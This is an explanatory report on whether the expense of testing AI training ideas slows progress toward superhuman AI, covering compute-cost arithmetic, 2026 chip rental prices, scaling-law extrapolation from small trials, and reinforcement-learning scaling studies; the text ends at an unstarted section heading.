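# Does the Cost of Testing AI Training Ideas Hold Back Superhuman AI?

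## What it means to try out a training idea

An AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. A training idea is a proposal for doing that computation differently, such as by changing the model's internal design or the mix of text it learns from. Testing the idea requires training a model that way. This takes hours or days for a small model, but it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest ones, and few organisations can risk that much on an experiment that may fail. The question is whether this expense holds back superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research itself.

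### From raw text to a working model

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude all start with a stage called pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model, given a run of tokens, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and calculates an error figure called the loss. It makes trillions of these comparisons during pretraining. A rule called the optimizer uses the loss to adjust the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, shifting each one slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. The model learns some grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

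Compute is the computing power that all this takes. Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. SmolLM3, an open model from the AI company Hugging Face, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens of text, so the rule gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but they rarely publish the details of their work, whereas Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the project in unusual detail, including the attempts that failed.

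Pretraining produces a model that can continue text plausibly but is not yet a useful assistant, so shorter training stages follow. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the post that introduced the model, describes a "mid-training" stage that began by training on 100 billion more tokens to increase the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Developers then typically train the model on worked examples of good answers, and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For a small model, these later stages can take few people and little hardware. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a company's account of its own work, reports that one researcher reproduced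 the sequence from mid-training to reinforcement learning on a single compute node within weeks.

Reinforcement learning is also the main method behind reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. These models write out their working at length before they answer, and they can give a better answer by using more compute as they do so. Extra compute can therefore improve performance both during training and each time somebody uses the model.

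### What counts as an idea, and why it needs a run

Developers can change almost any part of this process. An architecture idea changes the model's internal design. One that many developers have adopted concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. A standard model stores separate data on those tokens for each of its dozens of attention units. Hugging Face calculates that in a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, this data would fill 20 gigabytes of memory for about 8,000 tokens. Having groups of units share the data reduces the memory needed. Developers can calculate that saving by hand, but not how much worse the model will perform, if it gets worse at all.

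A training idea can also be a new optimizer. Of eight open models that Hugging Face compares, seven used AdamW and one, the Chinese model Kimi K2, used a newer optimizer called MuonClip. Another kind of idea is a data recipe, which specifies which texts go into training and in what proportions. In reinforcement learning, the ideas concern which problems to give the model and how to score its attempts. An employee of a leading AI company told a 2025 workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments, according to the workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

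According to Hugging Face, people have tried to predict by reasoning alone which of these ideas will work, and their intuitions keep failing. In its best example, adding scientific papers to the training data does not produce stronger models and can even harm small ones, although the papers are carefully written and dense with knowledge. The reason is apparently that the papers share a narrow, specialised style, while models learn best from varied text. That explanation is sensible, but people arrived at it only after seeing the result.

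Two changes that each help can also cancel out when combined, so Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, keeping it if it helps, and testing the next change against the improved version. Even after a trial is finished, its loss can mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but it may not be more capable. So a trial needs both a training run and a set of tests sensitive enough to tell a real improvement from noise.

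### Trials, final runs and serving users

AI companies spend compute on trials, final training runs, and serving users. A trial is a training run, at any scale, made to find out whether an idea works. A final training run produces a model meant for use. Serving users means running the finished model to answer their requests. This report is about experiment compute, which includes only the compute spent on trials.

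The standard trial for SmolLM3 trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. It took eight chips about a day and a half, or roughly 300 chip-hours, about a thousandth of the 276,480 used in the final run. But the team ran more than a hundred trials of various sizes, which together used 115,200 chip-hours, or about 42 percent as much as the final run. Another 46,080 went to debugging and to a restart after an unexpected scaling problem spoiled the first trillion tokens of training. The team needed this much compute even though it started from a proven design and had a working recipe from an earlier model.

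Whether a training run is a trial or a final run depends on its purpose, and the largest runs can be both. The first final run with a new recipe is also its first full-scale test. A laboratory that wants to learn beforehand how well the recipe works at scale has to pay for a near-frontier experiment, a trial whose size is a large fraction of the biggest training runs of its day. Most worries about cost are about these experiments, since almost any serious team can afford a 300-hour trial.

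### Two sources of better models

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they use it more efficiently. The second is called algorithmic progress, and it is usually measured in compute multipliers. An idea that lets a model reach the same performance with half the compute has a multiplier of two.

To separate the two sources, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) starts from the observation that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Write *C* for a model's capability score, *F* for its training FLOP, and

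*C* = *k* · log₁₀ *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates *k* from families of models that share one recipe but differ in compute, so *b* stays constant while *F* varies. This lets it calculate *b* for every other model and track the best value over time. If *b* rises by *d*, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 10^(*d*/*k*), which is the multiplier.

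By this method, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year if training compute stayed constant. The best models gained about 0.6 units a year in total, so algorithms and increased compute each contributed roughly half. In its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, equates the algorithmic gain to a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

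That figure is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of performance falls, and one version of its analysis gives an average of 44-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is at the low end, with about 2.1-fold a year, which compounds to a total multiplier of 3,360. These studies do not measure quite the same thing, but the range is wide enough that no argument should rely on one exact rate.

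*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms, to changes whose multiplier grows with the scale of the model. These changes help little on a small model and a great deal on a large one. Some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries may therefore come from old ones becoming more effective as compute grows, which makes the two sources of progress harder to separate. Small trials can also undervalue the ideas that matter most at large scale. The result rests partly on extrapolation, and the paper says only that compute "may" explain most of the progress.

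Progress in 2026 has been fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the Rosetta Stone method to many benchmarks at once. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Globaia explains that only the distance between two models is meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning training, and its table shows the best score rising from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that scores at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and not because training compute grew faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* observes that the general acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided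 with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. This timing is only weak evidence of cause, but it makes it plausible that one family of training ideas can move the whole frontier, and that leaving such a family untested would mean losing a lot of progress.

### A billion-dollar question

In a short forum post from February 2025, Kailuo Wang put the worry in an extreme form by asking whether a billion-dollar test run could unlock superhuman AI. Under the proposal, the model would use a large amount of compute while answering, both to work on the question and to improve its method of answering. The post is a speculative note that Wang edited from an AI draft. It states the question well but should not count as evidence for an answer.

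The cost of testing matters in the way Wang's question suggests only if the idea is good and its value stays hidden at small scale. Suppose a model that improves its own answering method gains a little from a thousand dollars of compute and somewhat more from a million. Nobody would need to spend a billion to learn that the idea works, because the cheaper trials would show a trend and investors could decide whether to follow it. A billion-dollar test is necessary only if the cheaper trials show nothing or give misleading results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports gains that depend on scale, so this is possible in principle, though not necessarily likely for any particular idea. A laboratory with a hundred ideas that all fail at small scale has no obvious way to identify the one that would succeed at large scale.

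### Three claims to keep apart

Talk of compute "holding back" AI slides between claims of very different strength:

- **Untested ideas:** some training ideas never get the trial that would show their worth.
- **Slowdown:** progress is slower than it would be with more experiment compute.
- **Stall:** progress stops, or nearly stops, for lack of experiment compute.

Let *g*(*E*) be the pace of algorithmic progress when laboratories have experiment compute *E*, with everything else held fixed. Slowdown is the claim that *g* would rise if *E* rose. Stall is the claim that *g* is close to zero at the *E* that laboratories have. The claim about untested ideas does not involve *g*, so it cannot establish either of the others by itself.

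It is also the easiest to support. Hugging Face says that a team has neither the time nor the compute to test every component and every interaction, even though it was building only a small model. To show that the same holds for promising ideas at the largest laboratories, one would want their internal lists of proposals, with a record of which ones were tested and at what size, but outsiders do not have these. Toner and colleagues describe public information about research inside the companies as patchy and dependent on what the companies volunteer. Even a long list of untested ideas would prove little, because most ideas fail, and leaving a good one untested does no harm if another idea does the same job.

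Slowdown means that the same researchers would have progressed faster with more chips, which nobody can observe directly. The natural evidence would be a comparison of laboratories, or of one laboratory at different times, with different amounts of experiment compute but similar staff, data and starting methods. Such a comparison is difficult because laboratories with more chips also tend to attract stronger researchers and train bigger final models. And if much algorithmic progress consists of old ideas that pay off at scale, a laboratory's methods will seem to improve as its final runs grow, even if it runs no extra trials. A raw correlation between compute and progress would then overstate what the trials contributed. The size of the slowdown also matters. If doubling experiment compute would make one laboratory 5 percent faster and another twice as fast, both are slowed by a lack of compute,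 but only the second case should change anyone's forecast for superhuman AI.

Evidence for a stall would be measured progress flattening while talent and ideas remained plentiful, and ideally picking up again once more compute arrived. The record into 2026 shows no such pattern, but it covers only years in which compute grew quickly, so it can't show how progress would fare if compute stopped growing. The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. They listed compute among the possible bottlenecks, meaning inputs whose shortage limits the pace of the whole. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that when no bottleneck is visible, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether one has not yet slowed progress. A cleaner test would be for a laboratory to multiply its research effort several times over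 on a fixed stock of chips. If its progress barely sped up, the case for compute as the bottleneck would be strong.

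## What a trial costs, from thousands of dollars to a billion

Anyone can estimate the price of a training run from five numbers, by counting the operations the run needs and then calculating the rent on enough chips to do them.

### The arithmetic

The rule of thumb from the previous section gives the count:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these *N* includes only the parameters in use.

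The price then follows:

cost = *C* ÷ (*P* × *u* × 3,600) × *r*

*P* is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and *u* is utilization, the share of that speed that goes into useful training operations. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and *r* is the hourly rent for one chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to estimate the cost of two Chinese companies' models. Utilization is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower memory and connections.

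An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP in an hour. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, a billion dollars buys 400 million chip-hours, or about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 167 days to do this much computation, which could train a model with a trillion parameters on 96 trillion tokens.

The developer chooses *N* and *D*, so for an openly documented model, an outsider is mostly uncertain about *u* and *r*. Utilization can change the bill as much as rent. By the same rule of thumb, SmolLM3's final run achieved only about 0.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, half the rate in this example.

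### Chip rents in 2026

Until recently, $2.50 an hour was a fair assumption for renting an H100. For the 2025 model GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3, in line with an industry trend of about $2. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 rents rose. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60 percent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the related H200 and 120 percent for the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

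How much a customer pays depends heavily on the contract. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on October 1 to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Completed deals can be much cheaper than list prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an October transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised rate of $3.53, though the median comes from only 36 listings.

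With a newer chip at a current price, a billion dollars buys about a third less computation than in the worked example. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the same numerical precision, so at 40 percent utilization it does 3.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At Nebius's $8.50 an hour, a billion dollars buys 118 million chip-hours, or 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example's full 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $1.5 billion on B200s, or $1.8 billion on H100s at $4.50 an hour. The B200's main advantage is speed, since 100,000 of them would finish the run in 74 days.

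A developer can recover some of this by training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Denain and Wu assume a peak speed about 50 percent higher for the one model in their sample that used 8-bit numbers. That would cut the cost by a third if utilization stayed the same.

Rents may also fall again. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that SpaceX, which rents out spare chips, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had just declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. The reduced price is still higher than Nebius's, so there is no single market rate for a trial.

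### The price of smaller trials

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so reducing both tenfold cuts the cost of a run a hundredfold. The table scales down the original example this way and shows each trial's cost under both sets of assumptions.

| Share of the full run | Parameters; tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost on H100s at $2.50 | Cost on B200s at $8.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
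| 1/10,000 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10²² | 40,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 32 billion; 3 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 400,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 1/100 | 100 billion; 10 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Full scale | 1 trillion; 96 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 400 million | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |

Useful trials can be far smaller than any of these. The standard SmolLM3 trial, at roughly 300 chip-hours, would cost $750 at the lower rent, and a few together would cost thousands of dollars. The entire SmolLM3 project would cost about $1.1 million. A laboratory could run 10,000 trials of the size in the table's first row for the price of one full-scale trial, but this would help only if runs that small can show which ideas are worth pursuing.

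The table gives the price of one run, but a comparison needs two, one with the change and one without. A laboratory testing changes to its current recipe at small scale usually already has the run without the change. At full scale it may have no matching run, and few laboratories would spend another billion dollars on one. The researchers would then have to compare the result with a prediction of how the unchanged recipe would have performed.

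### The largest known runs

As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the size of the billion-dollar example, but Epoch AI estimates that the run cost only $490 million. It assumed that each chip rented for about $2 an hour, and its estimate of 246 million H100-hours implies about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, 40 percent more than in the example. These estimates are uncertain because they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

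The cost of a training run can be very uncertain even when outsiders know roughly where and when the model was trained. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour, and the high ends give $1.2 billion at $3. The true cost is probably well inside that range, because it would reach either end only if the estimates of cluster size, run length and hourly price were all wrong in the same direction.

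There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not publish the parameters or most training details. A billion-dollar trial would therefore be about as large as the biggest run outsiders can measure, but may be smaller than the biggest run a laboratory has done.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best for pretraining and worst for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts one token at a time, which uses a chip much less efficiently than training on finished text. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Each useful operation costs four times as much as in the worked example at 10 percent utilization, and forty times as much at 1 percent. The factor of six also covers only training, so an estimate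 has to add about two FLOP per parameter for every token the model writes. Reinforcement learning has been behind much recent progress, so its trials may be among the most valuable as well as the hardest to price.

Trials of any kind tend to waste more chip time than final runs. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, which use rented hours without producing useful FLOP. Large runs go wrong too. SmolLM3's restart wasted a trillion tokens of training, and a billion-dollar run that lost the same share would waste about $90 million. A laboratory also pays for many trials that lead to no product, which is one reason final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

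The formula omits staff costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. The staff figure covers the whole development of a model, including its experiments. Staff costs do not rise in proportion to the size of a run, so they make up a larger share of the cost of small trials. A researcher who spends months preparing and interpreting a $100,000 trial may well cost more than the chips. The formula also omits evaluation, which can be expensive for reasoning models because they write long answers to every test question.

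The formula's most important omission is probably time. It gives the same price for 100,000 chips running for 167 days and for 1,000 chips running for 46 years, but only the first is useful. Even at 167 days per trial, a laboratory could complete only two a year if the second depended on the result of the first. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and this growth may end after 2027. Developers would then need more chips at once to keep scaling at the same pace.

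A run that uses more chips at once leaves fewer for other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You considers a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $1.7 billion at the worked example's rates. He estimates that it would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, so the run would probably have occupied around half of them for three months. He thought this would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run other experiments. The full cost to OpenAI would have included the value of the work it had to postpone.

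### Renting the run and buying the cluster

Using 100,000 H100s for 167 days costs a billion dollars, and buying them costs several times more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. At that rate, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s costs $5 billion. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

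One run uses up only part of the owner's $5 billion purchase, though. Spread evenly over a useful life of six years, the purchase comes to about $380 million for the 167-day run, and operating expenses add roughly $65 million. The run therefore costs its owner about $450 million, less than half the rental price, as long as the cluster has other work for the rest of its life. This estimate leaves out interest, and the chips may become obsolete in less than six years.

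The research literature shows a similar gap. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* compares one method based on hardware wear and energy with another based on cloud rents, and the rental method gives costs about twice as high on average. But for Grok 4, Epoch AI's rental and ownership methods both gave $490 million. The gap depends on the assumed rent, and the rent increases of 2026 have probably widened it again. A company that bought its chips earlier does not pay those higher rents, but it gives up the chance to charge them. For a company without chips, the hourly rate understates the commitment, because cloud providers now often require multiyear contracts with up to 30 percent paid up front.

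### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, their sample contained 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

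Newer figures point to faster growth. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Its other estimates imply roughly the same rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar spent on AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

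The cost of the most expensive single run has grown more slowly than that rate, as far as outsiders can tell. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time and shows a roughly tenfold increase from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or about a doubling each year, with the latest value still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Laboratories may have put more of their money into things other than ever-larger single runs. Missing data could also explain the slower growth, because the database cannot include the cost of a run that nobody outside the laboratory can estimate.

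Large training runs below the record size are becoming common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million at the worked example's rates. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 models above that size by the start of 2027.

These trends make some trials cheaper and others more expensive. A trial of fixed size gets cheaper as chips improve, apart from interruptions like the rise in chip rents in 2026. SemiAnalysis's leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does the work of about three A100s, so the same run would now take about 20 million H100-hours and cost around $50 million at $2.50 an hour. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one site could complete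 that many a month in December 2025, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Training a model like GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, is now a medium-sized experiment. But a trial that has to be a tenth as large as the newest models becomes about 3.5 times as expensive each year, on Epoch AI's figures. Whether testing an idea becomes more affordable therefore depends on whether it can be tested at a fixed size or has to be tried near the frontier.

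## Testing on small models, and where it misleads

Labs test new ideas on small models and rarely at full scale. They train the models with and without the idea, measure the difference, and extrapolate to the size they care about. A trial costing thousands of dollars can then replace one costing hundreds of millions, provided the trend in small models continues in large ones.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

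The extrapolation relies on a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or compute. A common form for pretraining is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the loss after training with compute *C*. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. The constant *a* sets its size, and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

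Researchers first train several models of different sizes with their current recipe and fit *E*, *a* and *b* to the final losses, then do the same with the new idea included. They use the two curves to calculate how much compute the current recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss. The compute multiplier is that amount divided by the compute the new recipe needs. If the idea lowers *a* to *a*′ and leaves *E* and *b* unchanged, the multiplier is (*a*/*a*′)^(1/*b*) at every scale.

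As an invented example, suppose *E* is 1.7, *b* is 0.1, *C* is measured in units of 10²¹ FLOP, and the idea lowers *a* from 1 to 0.96. The multiplier is then (1/0.96)¹⁰, or about 1.5. On H100s at $2.50 an hour, three test runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would cost about $190,000 in total, while the target run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million. The matching test runs with the old recipe can serve as the comparison for many ideas.

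| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss with the idea, *b* = 0.1 | Loss with the idea, *b* = 0.096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.700 | 2.660 | 2.660 |
| 10²² | 2.494 | 2.463 | 2.470 |
| 10²³ | 2.331 | 2.306 | 2.317 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.016 | 2.004 | 2.018 |

The last column shows what happens if the idea also makes *b* slightly smaller. This version still beats the old recipe in all three small trials, but at 10²⁶ FLOP it is worse, with a multiplier of 0.95. In the small trials, the losses of the two versions differ by at most 0.011. Two runs of the same recipe also end with slightly different losses, because they start from different random numbers. If that noise is around 0.01, the researchers cannot tell from these trials whether they have a 50 percent improvement or a slightly worse recipe.

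If an idea still looks good, researchers test it in a larger trial. This lets them check the forecast and add a point to the curve closer to the target.

### A funnel for a billion-dollar run

Suppose a laboratory is planning a billion-dollar final run and has a thousand ideas for improving it. It gives each idea a $100,000 trial. The best hundred then get $1 million trials, the best ten of those get $10 million trials, and the best one gets a $100 million trial. Each round costs $100 million, so the four rounds cost $400 million, whereas trying every idea at full scale would cost $1 trillion. A real laboratory would combine many of the surviving ideas, but the arithmetic is easier with a single winner.

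The laboratory spends $400 million however accurate the small trials are, but the quality of the winner depends on their accuracy. Suppose ten of the thousand ideas would be valuable at full scale. If each of these has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the first two cuts, about eight of the ten ideas in the $10 million round will be valuable, and even a random choice among those ten would pick a valuable one 81 percent of the time. That figure falls to 25 percent if the chance of surviving each cut is 50 percent, and to 1 percent if the trials are no better than chance.

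Noise alone can make many bad ideas look promising. Suppose all thousand ideas were useless and random variation in the measured improvement had a standard deviation of 0.01. About 23 would still appear to improve the loss by at least 0.02, which at the smallest size in the table would look like a multiplier of 1.2 or more. The laboratory can rule these out by repeating the trial.

Repeating the small trial does not help with an idea that works only in large models, because the idea will fail every time. The laboratory could reserve ten of its hundred second-round places for rejected ideas, but if it chose them at random, each would have only about a 1 percent chance of a place. It would do better to choose ideas that theory suggests will improve with scale. If it has no such theory, it has to skip the uninformative small trials and start with larger ones, which quickly raises the cost.

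| Cheapest trial that gives useful information | Trials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 1,000, then 100, 10 and 1 | $400 million |
| $1 million | 1,000, then 10 and 1 | $1.2 billion |
| $10 million | 1,000, then 1 | $10.1 billion |
| $100 million | 1,000 | $100 billion |

In the first row, experiments add a manageable amount to the cost of the final run. In the last row, no laboratory could test more than a small fraction of its ideas. Most of the disagreement about whether testing costs hold AI back is therefore about which row is closest to the truth, and that probably depends on the kind of idea being tested.

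### Where extrapolation has worked

OpenAI provided the best-known success in 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes fitting a formula of the kind above to smaller models trained with the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's internal code. A run the size of GPT-4's would now cost around $50 million, so the largest of the smaller runs would cost about $5,000.

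This prediction was for one recipe, though, and choosing between two takes more precision. In the worked example, an error of half a percent in the predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 0.01, nearly as large as the idea's whole benefit. Loss is also easier to predict than particular skills. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but it acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict.

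Small trials also became more useful when researchers learned how to transfer settings from small models to large ones. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. A rate that suits a small model can be badly wrong for a larger one, so a good idea may fail in the larger model only because of its settings. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues changed how a model's starting values and learning rates depend on its width, so that the best settings stay nearly constant as the model grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining run.

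*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of large models now commonly fit a power law to the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate it to larger ones. Without a method like this, each larger trial would need its own expensive search for good settings.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pretraining had scaling laws years before reinforcement learning did. Meanwhile, developers increased their spending on reinforcement learning more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Because researchers had no reliable way to identify promising methods in advance, progress depended on large experiments that most academics could not afford. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) set out to solve this problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement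 Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s.

They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A pass rate cannot rise above 100 percent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

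*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches with more training. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. A method can therefore be better by reaching its ceiling sooner or by having a higher one.

The two are easy to confuse in a short trial. Suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have a *B* of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and a *C*mid of 2,000 chip-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and a *C*mid of 4,000. After 2,000 chip-hours, the first has a pass rate of 0.35 and the second 0.33. They are level at 4,000. By 100,000 the first has reached 0.49 and the second 0.58, so a laboratory that chose the leader at 2,000 would have discarded the better method.

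Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better on small budgets fell behind in the extrapolation to large ones. But they could often identify the better method early by estimating *A* and *B* from the first part of a run instead of comparing the latest scores. They usually left the first 1,500 chip-hours out of the fit, because including them made it less stable.

They narrowed their options in stages, using more compute per run at each. They first tried changes in an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours each, partly because some changes made training unstable beyond that point. They then combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in runs of 16,000 chip-hours, each with one component removed. For each run, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 chip-hours and predicted the rest. Finally, they ran the full recipe for 100,000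 chip-hours. If a GB200 rents for $8.50 an hour, Nebius's price for the related B200, the first trials cost about $30,000 each, the second-round runs $136,000 each, and the final run $850,000.

Most of the changes they tested affected how quickly the model improved but barely moved its ceiling. One exception was using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that writes the model's attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, and the added precision reduces this mismatch. A laboratory without that fix could easily have run into the lower ceiling and blamed whichever idea it was testing.

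Khatri and colleagues tested the method mainly by checking whether the curve could predict the rest of a long run. They fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the final run and extrapolated to 100,000. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extrapolated to 45,000. In both cases, the later measurements closely followed the predicted curve.

That is a much easier prediction than OpenAI's. It extends a run by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. It also keeps the model fixed, so it does not forecast how the method would work in a larger one. Model size matters a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, reports that Scout matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Extrapolations also held up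 best for stable recipes, and a laboratory may not discover that a recipe is unstable until it tries a longer run. The study makes medium-sized trials of reinforcement learning more informative, but even the 100,000-hour run used only about a thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

### When the ranking changes with scale

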